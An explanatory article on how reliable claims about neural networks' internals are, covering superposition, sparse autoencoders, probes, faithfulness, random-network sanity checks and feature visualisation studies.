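# How reliable are claims about what happens inside neural networks?

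## What a claim about a network's internals says

A neural network is a computer program that gets its behaviour from a large collection of numbers, called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights over many examples until the network's outputs are right often enough. People design the procedure but don't choose the weights themselves, so they have to find out afterwards what the network learned. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, starts from this gap between designing the training and knowing what it produced. Research that tries to close the gap is called interpretability, and the branch that studies the internal calculations, rather than only inputs and outputs, is called mechanistic interpretability.

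A network consists of layers of units. For a given input, each unit produces a number called its activation. In a simple image network, a unit multiplies the activations of the layer below by its weights and adds up the products. It outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, a rule called ReLU. A unit with a high activation is said to "fire". One can also treat a layer's activations as a point in a space with one axis per unit. A mixture of units, such as equal parts of unit 3 and unit 8, is then a direction between their axes. Directions matter because a network can represent something with a mixture of units instead of a single unit.

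### One unit, several meanings

Much of the early evidence comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe units that respond to curves at a particular angle, units that respond to dog heads, and a unit that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They looked for a property that the cat parts and car fronts shared and found none. Images computed to activate the unit contained whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. Researchers call a unit that responds to unrelated things polysemantic.

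The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. A feature here is a property of the input, such as "contains a dog". Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give an example small enough to work by hand. Take two features, dog and car, each equal to 1 if present and 0 if absent, and store both in a single number:

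h = dog − car

The reader takes a positive h to mean a dog and a negative h to mean a car. This works unless a picture contains both, in which case h is 0 and the reader detects neither. If dogs and cars each appear independently in 5% of pictures, both appear in one picture in 400. The expected total error is 0.005, compared with 0.05 for a scheme that stores dogs perfectly and ignores cars. The scheme depends on the features being rare and on the reader being able to set negative values to zero. A purely linear reader, which can only rescale h and add a constant, recovers at most half the variance of either feature.

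In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that small networks can learn such arrangements. They gave a network five features to store in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, as the points of a pentagon. A space of n dimensions holds only n perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. Olah and colleagues report what looks like the same thing in InceptionV1, where one layer has a clean car detector and the next spreads the car feature over several units that mostly detect dogs.

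In late 2026, Barez and colleagues still listed superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. A polysemantic unit does not prove it. Shi and colleagues point out that if two features lie along perpendicular directions at 45 degrees to the unit axes, both units respond to both features even though the features don't overlap. The assumption that features are straight directions also has exceptions, since some language models appear to arrange the days of the week in a circle.

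Researchers do not agree on what "feature" means. Elhage and colleagues considered defining it as any function of the input, or as any property a person can understand. They preferred to define it as a property that a large enough network would reliably represent with a dedicated unit, though they conceded that this is slightly circular. Barez and colleagues also require that changing the feature changes the network's behaviour. Two researchers who both report "a feature for dogs" may therefore be making different claims.

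### The forms an interpretation can take

A saliency map marks the parts of a single image that supposedly drove the network's output, often by estimating how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. It doesn't show what the network did with those pixels. To make a feature visualisation, a program adjusts an image step by step to raise one unit's activation as far as possible, and the researcher looks at the result. To label a unit, researchers collect the inputs that activate it most and give it a word or phrase, such as "dog head".

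Because units are so often polysemantic, many researchers now label something else. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that takes a layer's activations, x, and rewrites them as a weighted sum of items from a large learned dictionary:

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + b

Each d is a direction, each z is a number giving how strongly that direction is present, and b is a fixed offset. The dictionary items are called latents. In the standard version, which Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, set out, training minimises the average over many inputs of

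‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activations and the copy. The right-hand term adds up the sizes of all the z's, so every active latent adds to the penalty, and λ sets the penalty's weight. A higher λ gives fewer active latents and a worse copy. Some newer designs drop the penalty and limit the number of active latents directly. The dictionaries are big. For Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, Korznikov and colleagues used 73,728 latents, 32 for every dimension of the layer.

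Researchers hope that a dictionary that rebuilds the activations from few items will consist of the network's own features. This hope is reasonable, but nothing in this objective refers to those features, to meaning, or to dogs, so a latent is only a candidate for a feature until someone checks that it matches one.

A circuit is a subset of a network's units or features, along with the connections between them, that supposedly work together to carry out some behaviour. In the most recent form of claim, a language model, sometimes specially trained for the task, receives activations and describes in writing what they represent.

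### Four claims in "this unit detects dogs"

All these methods tend to end in short sentences, and the short sentences are ambiguous. In a 2020 conference talk, Olah, in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, asked of one unit in InceptionV1, number 4b:409, whether it is a dog head detector. Someone who answers yes could mean any of the following:

1. The unit fires on dogs.
2. An observer can read from the unit's activation whether a dog is present.
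3. The network uses the unit to recognise dogs.
4. The unit carries out a stated step of an algorithm for recognising dogs.

The claim about firing is the easiest to test. It fails if dog pictures leave the unit near zero, or if other pictures excite it just as much. People tend to forget to check other pictures, but anyone who showed InceptionV1's cat-and-car unit only animals would have concluded that it detects cats. Even with the right pictures, other explanations have to be ruled out. Olah named two for 4b:409, which might detect snouts or a fur texture found only on heads. The feature visualisation counted against both, since it showed snout, eyes and fur in a head-like arrangement. For the curve units, Olah and colleagues assembled seven kinds of evidence, including responses to artificial curves and to rotated photographs, and still would not rule out that something else occasionally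 triggers them.

To test what an observer can read from a unit, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the property from the activations alone. If the probe does no better than a guess made without the activations, the claim fails, but only for that type of probe. For example, a linear probe on the dog-minus-car number would do badly, while a slightly richer one would do almost perfectly. A unit that fires for everything except dogs would pass this test and fail the previous one, because its activation is a very good indicator of whether the input is a dog.

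A probe's success also needs careful interpretation. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) describes an experiment on artificial text with probes trained on representations that lacked the concept in question. Accuracy was about 50%, as it should be, when the concept was unrelated to a second property that the representations did contain, but it rose as the correlation between the two increased. Similarly, if most dogs in a photo collection stand on grass, a unit that responds to grass will look like one that responds to dogs.

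A probe can find information that the network does not use. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, built a small network in which a probe finds information that, by design, does not affect the output. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews similar results in trained networks, where removing a property that probes could read well did not necessarily reduce the model's performance much. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) therefore treats probes as a way to generate hypotheses about causes, which must then be tested by other methods.

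Ablating a unit, which means switching it off, would refute the claim that the network uses it to recognise dogs if dog recognition stayed as good as before and no other units had compensated. An ablation that hurt recognition of dogs, cats and lorries equally would not support the claim either. When Olah's team removed a unit for right-facing heads and necks, InceptionV1 began to misclassify animals facing right, which is the specific damage one would expect. The size of the effect also matters. Shi and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment on units that fire on French text. Switching one off raised the prediction error by 8% in a language model with 70 million weights, but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion, so very little in the larger model depends on its unit even though it fires on French.

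A claim about an algorithm is the most demanding kind, because it must specify what the unit receives, what it computes and what happens next. Geiger and colleagues illustrate the test with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that some group of units holds the sum of the first two numbers, and the network then adds the third. To test this, researchers run the network on 4, 5 and 6, copy the group's activations, and paste them into a run on 1, 2 and 3. If the hypothesis is right, the output will be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, and any other output refutes it. A score for the group's importance could not settle whether the group holds that sum. The same paper includes a network in which two groups do different jobs, but a standard importance score fails to distinguish them.

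Olah and colleagues propose an algorithm by which InceptionV1 detects dog heads. Two mirrored pathways detect left-facing and right-facing heads, each pathway suppresses the other, and later units respond to heads facing either way. Suppose someone claims that unit 4b:409 performs that last step. Then copying the left-facing units' activations from a dog photo into a run on an empty street should make 4b:409 fire, and copying them into a run on a right-facing dog should weaken the right-facing units' response. If neither happens, the account is wrong, even if 4b:409 fires on every picture of a dog and the network fails without it.

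Shi and colleagues use a finer, six-level scale that distinguishes, for example, between finding the network's own direction for a feature and just finding a direction from which the feature can be read. They also warn that meeting one level doesn't always mean meeting the levels below it.

### Plausible and faithful

People find some explanations convincing for reasons that have little to do with the network. An explanation is called plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. Both terms were already in use when Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, criticized many researchers for conflating them.

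Suppose InceptionV1 labels a photo "beagle", and the explanation is that unit 4b:409 detected a dog's head. This is highly plausible, because a person would say roughly the same about their own judgement. But it is unfaithful if the unit responds to fur instead, or if other units produced the label. An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. "This dog unit carries part of the car feature" sounds like a mistake in the analysis, but if Olah and colleagues are right about InceptionV1, it faithfully describes several units there.

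An explanation's usefulness does not show that it is accurate either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would quickly learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though none of the highlights accurately describes how the model works. They worry most about cases like a judge reading a prediction of reoffending along with a persuasive but unfaithful explanation of it.

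Asking people to rate explanations therefore measures plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people understood the model well enough to judge an explanation of it, they would not need the explanation. They also expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful, since any simplification loses something. They ask for faithfulness to be reported in degrees, for particular models, tasks or inputs, rather than as a yes or no.

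### Why there is no answer key

Every training photo of a dog is labeled "dog", so anyone can check whether the network's output is right. 4b:409 has no such label, because nobody assigned it a function and training scored only the final output.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) attributes the difficulty to a decision process that nobody can observe directly. Geiger and colleagues stress that a network is a closed system in which a researcher can record and alter every number. The two positions are compatible, though they seem to conflict. A printout of all the arithmetic would be a perfectly faithful explanation, but no one could follow it, and nobody can look up how the arithmetic translates into terms like "dog head".

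Researchers can check a claim about a network's internals directly only in systems where they planted the answer themselves. Korznikov and colleagues did this with artificial activations and found that most of the SAE designs they tried could rebuild the activations fairly well but missed over nine tenths of the planted features. For an ordinary trained network, researchers have to check indirectly, for example by testing whether the method gives a different result on a network with random weights or whether an intervention has the predicted effect.

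Indirect tests rely on assumptions. Jacovi and Goldberg found that one family of tests relies on the assumption that two models that make the same predictions must reason in the same way. But if every dog in the test photos wears a lead, two classifiers could make the same predictions even though one detects snouts and the other detects leads. Other tests rely on the assumption that similar inputs deserve similar explanations, or that each part of an input contributes independently of the rest. Because the tests rely on different assumptions, an explanation can pass one and fail another even when nobody has made an error.

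Day-to-day practice is even looser. *Position*, a 2026 paper by Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, argues that the field has put methods before definitions. The researchers used a language model to review 617 papers on explaining models from three leading conferences. Of these papers, 56% reported testing faithfulness, while 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve. In a separate survey answered by 34 researchers and practitioners, 44% said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality, and nearly a quarter had either assumed faithfulness or not evaluated it.

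## Comparing a trained network with a random one

Researchers can test an explanation of a trained network, even when they don't know the correct one, by repeating the same analysis on a system where the explanation cannot be true. This system is called the null model. It is usually a network with the same layers and connections but random weights, so it has learned nothing. Suppose a researcher finds a dog detector in a trained network. If the same analysis also turns up a dog detector in the random network, the original finding is poor evidence that training produced one.

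In the best-known example, from neuroscience, researchers in 2009 put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found places in the salmon's brain whose activity predicted the emotional situations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) attributes the error to a failure to correct for the number of tests. The analysis tests each of thousands of small volumes of brain, and a threshold with a 5% false alarm rate will produce about 50 false discoveries in every 1,000 tests on pure noise.

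### Counting random networks

One random network may score well or badly by luck, so it is better to use several. The test in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* works for any method that gives a score. Say a probe reads "dog" from a layer of a trained network with 90% accuracy. The researcher draws B sets of random weights, trains the same kind of probe on each of the resulting networks, and counts how many reach 90% or more. Then

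p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

If training made no difference to the score, the trained network would be as likely as any random one to score highest. With B = 20 random networks, that probability is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is the smallest p-value the test can give. This is just below the usual threshold of 0.05. If one random network matches the trained one, p rises to 2/21, about 0.095, and the result is no longer significant. With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, about 0.0099. Without the 1s added to the numerator and denominator, the p-value would be zero whenever none of the 20 random networks did as well as the trained one, and 20 tries cannot justify a p-value of zero.

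The researcher also has to decide which weights to randomise. Randomising all of them tests whether training mattered at all. In a language model, the researcher can instead keep the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent individual words, and randomise only the layers above them. The comparison then measures what the trained layers add to the information already in the embeddings.

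### Saliency maps in 2018

The test became well known in interpretability through saliency maps, which researchers had often judged by how good they looked. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tried two kinds of randomisation.

The weight test in "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" used Inception v3, a later relative of InceptionV1. The researchers made a saliency map for a picture, such as one of a small bird, then replaced the weights nearest the output with random numbers and made the map again. They continued towards the input in 17 stages until no trained weights were left, measuring at each stage how closely the new map resembled the original. They also randomised single layers while leaving the others trained, and repeated the work on small networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

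For the label test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training pictures, so that a 7 might be labelled "2", and trained a network until it got over 95% of them right. The network could do this only by memorising the labels, and it did no better than chance on new pictures. The researchers then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. They give a medical example: if a map of a CT scan stays the same when the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, the map explained nothing about the link between the scan and the diagnosis.

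| Method | How it makes the map | What happened as the weights became random |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Estimates how much the class score changes with each pixel | The map changed |
| GradCAM | Combines the activations of the last convolutional layer, weighted by their gradients | The map changed |
| Guided Backprop | Computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU on the way back | The map stayed the same |
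| Guided GradCAM | Multiplies the GradCAM and Guided Backprop maps | The map stayed the same |
| Gradient × input, Integrated Gradients | Multiply the gradient, or an average of gradients, by the picture | The object's outline stayed, but the plus and minus signs changed |

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the gradient and GradCAM passed and that the two "guided" methods failed. But on one of their four measures of similarity, GradCAM's maps clustered with those of the two methods that failed. In the label test, Guided Backprop's maps changed visibly but still marked most of the digit, and a person who saw only those maps could easily have accepted them.

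In a picture of a digit, the background pixels are 0, so a method that multiplies the gradient by the picture can only show the digit, even if the network is random. Edges appear for a different reason. Adebayo and colleagues derived the gradient for a network with a single convolutional layer, in which every unit applies the same small grid of weights to its own patch of the picture. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine units around it are on. That pattern is the same everywhere over a plain wall but changes at an edge, whatever the weights are. They also ran an edge detector, an image-processing routine that involves no network or training, and its output looked strikingly like a Guided Backprop map.

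### Objections to the saliency test

Later critics accepted that a map ought to depend on the network it explains. They doubted that this experiment measured such dependence well.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, attributed the similarity between the trained and random networks' maps to the test images. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, so a correct map for the trained network will highlight the digit, and a map for a random network may reasonably do so too. The maps can therefore match even if the method works perfectly. Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which the right answer depends on only part of the image. In one, each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the network had to name the one from a particular group of five categories, here the espresso. Guided Backprop highlighted only the espresso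 for the trained network but both halves for the random one, so it passed the test, as did the plain gradient.

The evidence for this is mostly example maps, but it is enough to refute the claim that Guided Backprop ignores the network's weights in general. It is not a reason to trust the method's maps of ordinary photographs, which Adebayo and colleagues found stayed the same even after they randomised every weight. Yona and Greenfeld concluded instead that the test may be too easy, because if both methods pass once the task is fair, the test gives no reason to prefer either.

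Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a worse problem with the test, which is that a method that returned random noise would get a top score. Two unrelated noise maps have almost no correlation, so the similarity between the maps before and after randomisation would be close to zero, which is what the test rewards. Gradients in ReLU networks look a lot like noise, which helps explain why the gradient did so well.

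They also argued that a good map should sometimes stay similar after randomisation. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them cannot respond to it either, so a faithful map will leave the lake blank however much one randomises the upper layers. In ResNet-34, an image network with connections that copy activations past each block of layers, the class scores before and after randomising a layer were still clearly correlated, so the network had not changed enough to expect a very different map.

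Binder and colleagues ranked the methods by a different test and got the opposite order. They blurred patches of a picture, guided by each method's map, and measured how the class score changed. Guided Backprop clearly beat the gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients. This test has weaknesses too, because blurring patches makes odd pictures of a kind the network never saw in training. But two reasonable tests can't both rank methods by faithfulness if their rankings are opposite. Binder and colleagues also cite later work in which Integrated Gradients passes only if the comparison keeps the plus and minus signs.

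In *Sanity Checks Revisited*, Hedström and colleagues (2023) tried to repair the weight test in two ways, which *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) also presents. One averages each map over several slightly altered copies of the picture, so that speckle counts for less. The other randomises all the weights at once and measures whether the map has become more complex, instead of scoring how similar the maps are. Hedström and colleagues report that both versions give more reliable results. The repairs are aimed at noise and biased similarity scores, and don't settle which pictures to use.

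### A random BERT

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* extended the comparison to a language model, Google's BERT from 2018. The researchers gave BERT random weights, fed it 300 sentences from film reviews, and looked for directions in its activations that correlated with whether a review was positive. They found a number of "significant" correlations across the layers. They had deliberately not corrected for multiple tests, to mirror the dead salmon study, and they expected the correlations to vanish after correction.

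Researchers used 1,000 sentences to train probes to tell positive reviews from negative ones. They trained the probes on every layer of the ordinary trained BERT and on 100 copies with random weights. Every layer of the trained model beat random guessing by a wide margin, a result that statistical correction does not remove. No layer did significantly better than the random copies, although the later layers came closer. In a similar experiment on parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers did better than the random copies.

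A probe can learn to recognize good reviews from the outputs of an untrained network because random weights preserve some of the information in the text. A random BERT starts from the same numbers each time the word "wonderful" appears, and enough of that survives the random layers for the probe to associate it with good reviews. Someone who compares the probe only with random guessing will credit the network with information that was already in its input.

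A trained network can also score higher than a random one. The same researchers trained probes on Pythia-160m, a small open language model, to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. They kept the trained embeddings in the null models and randomised the layers above. The probe scored about 0.45 on the embeddings alone, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average location. After the random layers, the score fell to about 0.38. The trained layers scored slightly higher than the embeddings, and by the last layer they were about 25 standard deviations above the random ones. The p-value doesn't reflect the size of this gap because it cannot go below 0.0099 with 100 null models. So this model's layers do add some geographic information, but much less than comparing the probe's score with guessing would suggest.

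### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

An SAE's latents should be a harder test, since the SAE has to learn its own dictionary without labelled examples. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models, which are transformers (the type of network behind most language models) with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They compared the trained models with several random versions. Some had every weight replaced with noise of the same average size and spread as the original weights, some kept the trained embeddings but randomized the other weights, and some were the models as they stood before the first step of training. As a further control, they ran the trained model with fresh noise in place of each word, so that the same word gave the model a different input each time it appeared.

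The researchers then scored 100 latents from each SAE. One language model described each latent based on the texts that activated it most. A language model was then given the description and asked to pick which of several marked words really activated the latent. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. SAEs trained on the random versions also reconstructed activations about as well as those trained on the trained model. In the smallest model, latents from the random versions scored lower than those from the trained version, and the gap narrowed as model size increased.

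The latents from the trained network differed from those from the random ones. In the random networks, most latents fired on one word or a few, such as "trainers", "papers" or "small". One fired on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving" and "Tony Stark", but its automatic description was about people or bodies with authority over something. Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each latent's activity spread over different words. The spread grew from layer to layer in the trained network but not in the random ones, and some of the trained network's latents fired on many different words while still matching their descriptions.

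This supports the main reply to the result, that the scoring is at fault. "Fires on the word trainers" is about the easiest description for a language model to apply, and a latent that fits it gets as high a score as one that tracks an abstract idea. On this view, the SAE has described the random network correctly, because a random network does pass along information about individual words. Heap and colleagues accept much of this. They say that SAEs may capture more from trained models than from random ones, and that the average score doesn't show it.

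They also offer a reason why a random network should suit an SAE at all. Suppose the input to a layer is

x = Dz

where the columns of D are feature directions and z lists their strengths, most of them zero. A layer that multiplies by random weights W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed but z has not, so the activations are still a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. Real layers also contain steps such as ReLU, which this algebra leaves out. When the team passed word vectors through a small random network with a ReLU, the output was easier to rebuild from a few latents than the input. The same happened with pure noise. They don't determine how much of the result comes from structure in the text and how much the random network adds.

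The data also matter. Heap and colleagues cite a 2024 study of chess models in which SAEs did considerably better on trained networks than on random ones. They suggest that a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare as a word like "serendipitous" is, so a random network may have no sparse pattern in its input to pass along. They also cite a 2023 experiment in which automated scores distinguished a trained one-layer language model from a random one, consistent with their own results on small models.

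### Sparse autoencoders that are partly random

Korznikov and colleagues randomized the SAE instead of the network. They first ran their experiment with planted features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each artificial activation from about 20 of them. They gave every SAE exactly 3,200 latents and set it to use about 20 at a time, based on information that nobody has about a real network.

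In the simpler version, all the planted features were equally common. Three of the four designs reached an explained variance of about 0.67, where 0 is no better than always guessing the average and 1 is a perfect copy, but they recovered almost none of the features. One of them recovered 3 out of 3,200. The fourth design, TopK, switches on a fixed number of latents for every input, and it recovered 99.9% of the features. In the more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four designs reached an explained variance of about 0.71, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

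The researchers checked the latents directly against the planted features, so better scoring would not help these three designs. The planted features were independent of one another, unlike real ones, but TopK again did best on a separate benchmark with correlated features. Its average similarity to the true features was 0.64, compared with 0.31 to 0.44 for the others at the same setting.

Nobody knows the true features of real language models, so Korznikov and colleagues built SAEs with restricted training as null models. One has a frozen decoder, so its dictionary directions stay random. Another has a frozen encoder, so random weights determine which inputs each latent responds to, and training can adjust only the threshold and the dictionary. In the "soft-frozen" version, the dictionary directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting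 point (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). The table gives average results over three training runs for one SAE design on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, with about 160 latents active at a time.

| SAE | Explained variance | Reading a concept from one latent | Editing a fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
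| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The reading score is the accuracy of a probe that uses only the best latent for a concept, such as a profession or a programming language. Guessing would score 0.5. For the editing score, the researchers swap some of the latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit changes the country the model gives for Paris to Japan but leaves the language as French. On automated descriptions, the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90.

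Korznikov and colleagues somewhat overstate the baselines' performance when they say in their summary that the baselines "match" fully trained SAEs. In 30 comparisons across layers, designs and two language models, the fully trained SAE was significantly better at rebuilding activations in all 30, at reading concepts in 21 and at editing in 20, though the gaps on the tasks were often small. The reading scores may be high partly because, with 73,728 latents to choose from, some will line up with almost any concept by chance.

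The soft-frozen SAE comes closest to the trained one overall, but it is also the least random. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of an arbitrary feature lying within reach of any of its directions is below one in 10^315. That figure applies to close matches, though. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a feature perpendicular to that point, which leaves plenty of room to learn. Tightening the limit to 0.95 lowers the 0.6 to about 0.3. In that experiment explained variance dropped to 0.69, but editing still scored 0.68 and reading 0.64. This room to learn therefore doesn't account for most of the result, and Korznikov and colleagues seem right that researchers cannot validate a dictionary with these scores. They present this as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a case against using them.

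### What failing and passing show

When a random network scores as well as a trained one, the score is not evidence that the explanation describes something learned, though the explanation might still be true. BERT may well represent whether a review is positive, even though the probe scored about the same on its layers as on random ones. The words alone can produce such a score, which leaves little room to measure what the network adds. Unlike a dead salmon's brain, a random network also responds to its input. It cannot contain a learned concept of authority, but it can contain a unit that fires on "Stark", and reporting that unit is a mistake only if someone presents it as a product of training.

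Passing this test shows only that the result depends on something that differs between the trained network and the null model, which might be a trivial property such as the size of the weights. Heap and colleagues found that models from before the first training step looked less like the trained model than its noise-filled versions did. They suspected that this was because only the noise-filled versions had weights of similar size to the trained model's. A saliency method that produces speckles also passes the test.

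Passing a comparison with random networks also doesn't show that an explanation correctly names what a unit detects. Suppose unit 4b:409 in InceptionV1 separates dog pictures from others better than the best unit in each of 100 random networks. (The comparison uses each network's best unit because 4b:409 was also chosen by searching through many units.) The p-value is then 0.0099, and training almost certainly contributed to the result. But a random network has no trained detector for fur or snouts either, so a unit that detected only fur could have passed just as easily.

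## Images computed to excite a unit

To find out whether a unit detects dog heads or only fur, researchers often compute a feature visualisation, an image that excites the unit as strongly as possible. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues introduced the underlying technique, activation maximisation, in 2009.

Even the photographs that excite the unit most contain a lot besides the cause. A dog's eyes nearly always appear with the rest of its face, so a set of dog photographs may not show which of the two the unit responds to. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) argued that computed images separate causes from things that only accompany them. Later critics doubted that these images explain how a unit responds to photographs.

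### From noise to a picture

Write f(x) for the unit's activation on an image x, where x lists the brightness of every pixel. The aim is to find

x* = argmax f(x)

which is the image with the highest activation. Nobody can try every possible image, so the program starts from random noise and repeats a small step:

x ← x + η · ∂f/∂x

The gradient, ∂f/∂x, gives the rate at which the activation changes as each pixel gets brighter, and η sets the step size. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) describes this procedure and notes that in general it finds only a local maximum, an image for which no small change can increase the activation. A different starting image may lead to a different result.

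Suppose a unit takes two neighbouring pixels, a and b, with brightness between 0 and 1, and computes 2a − b. If both pixels start at 0.5, the activation is 0.5. The gradient is 2 for a and −1 for b, so adding 0.1 times the gradient changes a to 0.7 and b to 0.4, and the activation rises to 1.0. After a few more steps, a reaches 1 and b reaches 0, leaving a bright pixel beside a dark one. A viewer would rightly conclude that the unit responds to that contrast. In a real network the gradient changes as the image changes, and Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert took 2,560 steps for each image.

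Researchers also have to choose exactly what the program maximises. In an image network, a unit usually means a channel, which applies the same detector at every position. Most of the images in *Feature Visualization* were computed to maximise the activation of a whole channel, so a pattern that excites the detector in one place tends to appear all over the image. For output units, the researchers preferred maximising a class's raw score to maximising its probability. The easiest way to raise the probability of "beagle" is often to make the other classes less likely, which doesn't require anything that looks like a beagle.

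### How constraints shape the image

Without further restrictions, this procedure produces pictures full of noise and fine patterns that excite the unit strongly but don't occur in real life. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert relate these patterns to adversarial examples, images with tiny alterations that cause a network to misclassify them. They attribute part of the problem to layers that shrink the image by skipping positions or pooling neighbouring ones, which leaves a checkerboard pattern in the gradient.

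Researchers therefore add constraints. A common version of the objective is

x* = argmax [ f(x) − λ₁‖x‖² − λ₂TV(x) ]

The first penalty discourages extreme pixel values. The second discourages speckle by penalising total variation (TV), the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. *SALVE* (2025) uses both penalties to visualise the latents of a sparse autoencoder, where f is the activation of a latent instead of a unit.

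The penalties can change what a viewer concludes. Suppose the program subtracts 1.5 times the difference between the pixels from the two-pixel unit's score. The bright-dark pair then scores 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, while two bright pixels score 1 − 0 = 1, so the program returns two bright pixels. A viewer would conclude that the unit detects brightness, although the bright-dark pair excites it twice as much. Real penalties are usually gentler, but *Feature Visualization* acknowledges that they suppress genuine edges along with the noise.

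Another constraint is to move the image before each step. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert shifted it by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. This removes fine patterns that excite the unit only in one exact position. They also described the image as a sum of waves of different widths and adjusted the waves instead of the pixels, which made coarse patterns easier to reach. They could not say whether this only sped up the search or changed which images it found.

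The strongest constraint limits the search to images that a second network, trained on real pictures, can generate. This gives the most realistic results. But if the image shows a complete dog, the unit may have responded only to the fur, and the second network may have added the rest of the dog because the two usually appear together. When this happens, the method loses much of its advantage over photographs.

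A single image can also show just one of the things that excite a unit. For unit 4a:143 in InceptionV1, the ordinary visualisation had eyes and downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert then computed several images at once, adding a term to the objective that rewarded differences between them. Some of these images had no eyes and one had upward curves, so the researchers revised their guess to fur texture. Photographs that excited the unit broadly fit this guess, including one of a spoon with the colour and texture of dog fur. However, the extra term can also add unrelated details to the images, such as eyes.

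### Experiments on people

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested whether the images help people predict how a unit will respond. In the main version, participants saw nine reference images that strongly excited a unit in InceptionV1 and nine that had the opposite effect. They then saw two new photographs and chose the one that strongly excited the unit. The reference images were computed with the 2017 method in some trials and were photographs in others. The researchers had included the photographs as a simple baseline and were surprised that participants chose correctly more often with them than with the computed images.

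The test was easy in one respect, because one of the new photographs always came from the top of the unit's range and the other from the bottom. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, gave people a harder task that tested the causal claim directly. They took a photograph that strongly excited a unit and made two copies, each with a square patch hidden. One patch was placed where it reduced the activation most, and the other where it reduced it least. Participants had to pick the copy that still excited the unit more. A visualisation that shows a unit responds to eyes and not to whole faces should help with this choice. The study involved 323 people recruited online, plus two of the researchers as experts.

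| Experiment | Participants | Computed images | Photographs | No reference images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues, 18 reference images | 10 | 82% | 92% | Close to 50% |
| The same task, repeated | 23 | 72% | 91% | Not reported here |
| One reference image | The same 23 | About 65% | 73% | Not reported here |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, hidden patches | 50 per condition | About 67% | 66–67% | 60% |

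Chance is 50% in every row. In the first experiment, people were also more confident with photographs and about 3.7 seconds faster per trial. Familiarity with neural networks made no significant difference. Results were also similar whether the researchers picked units known for clear visualisations or chose them at random, which counts against the suspicion that published examples are unusually good.

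Testing with photographs may give photographs an unfair advantage over visualisations. Borowski and colleagues argue that the test should use them anyway, because people want to know how a unit behaves on natural images. This seems right for most purposes, but it leaves open whether visualisations are better for predicting behaviour on strange inputs.

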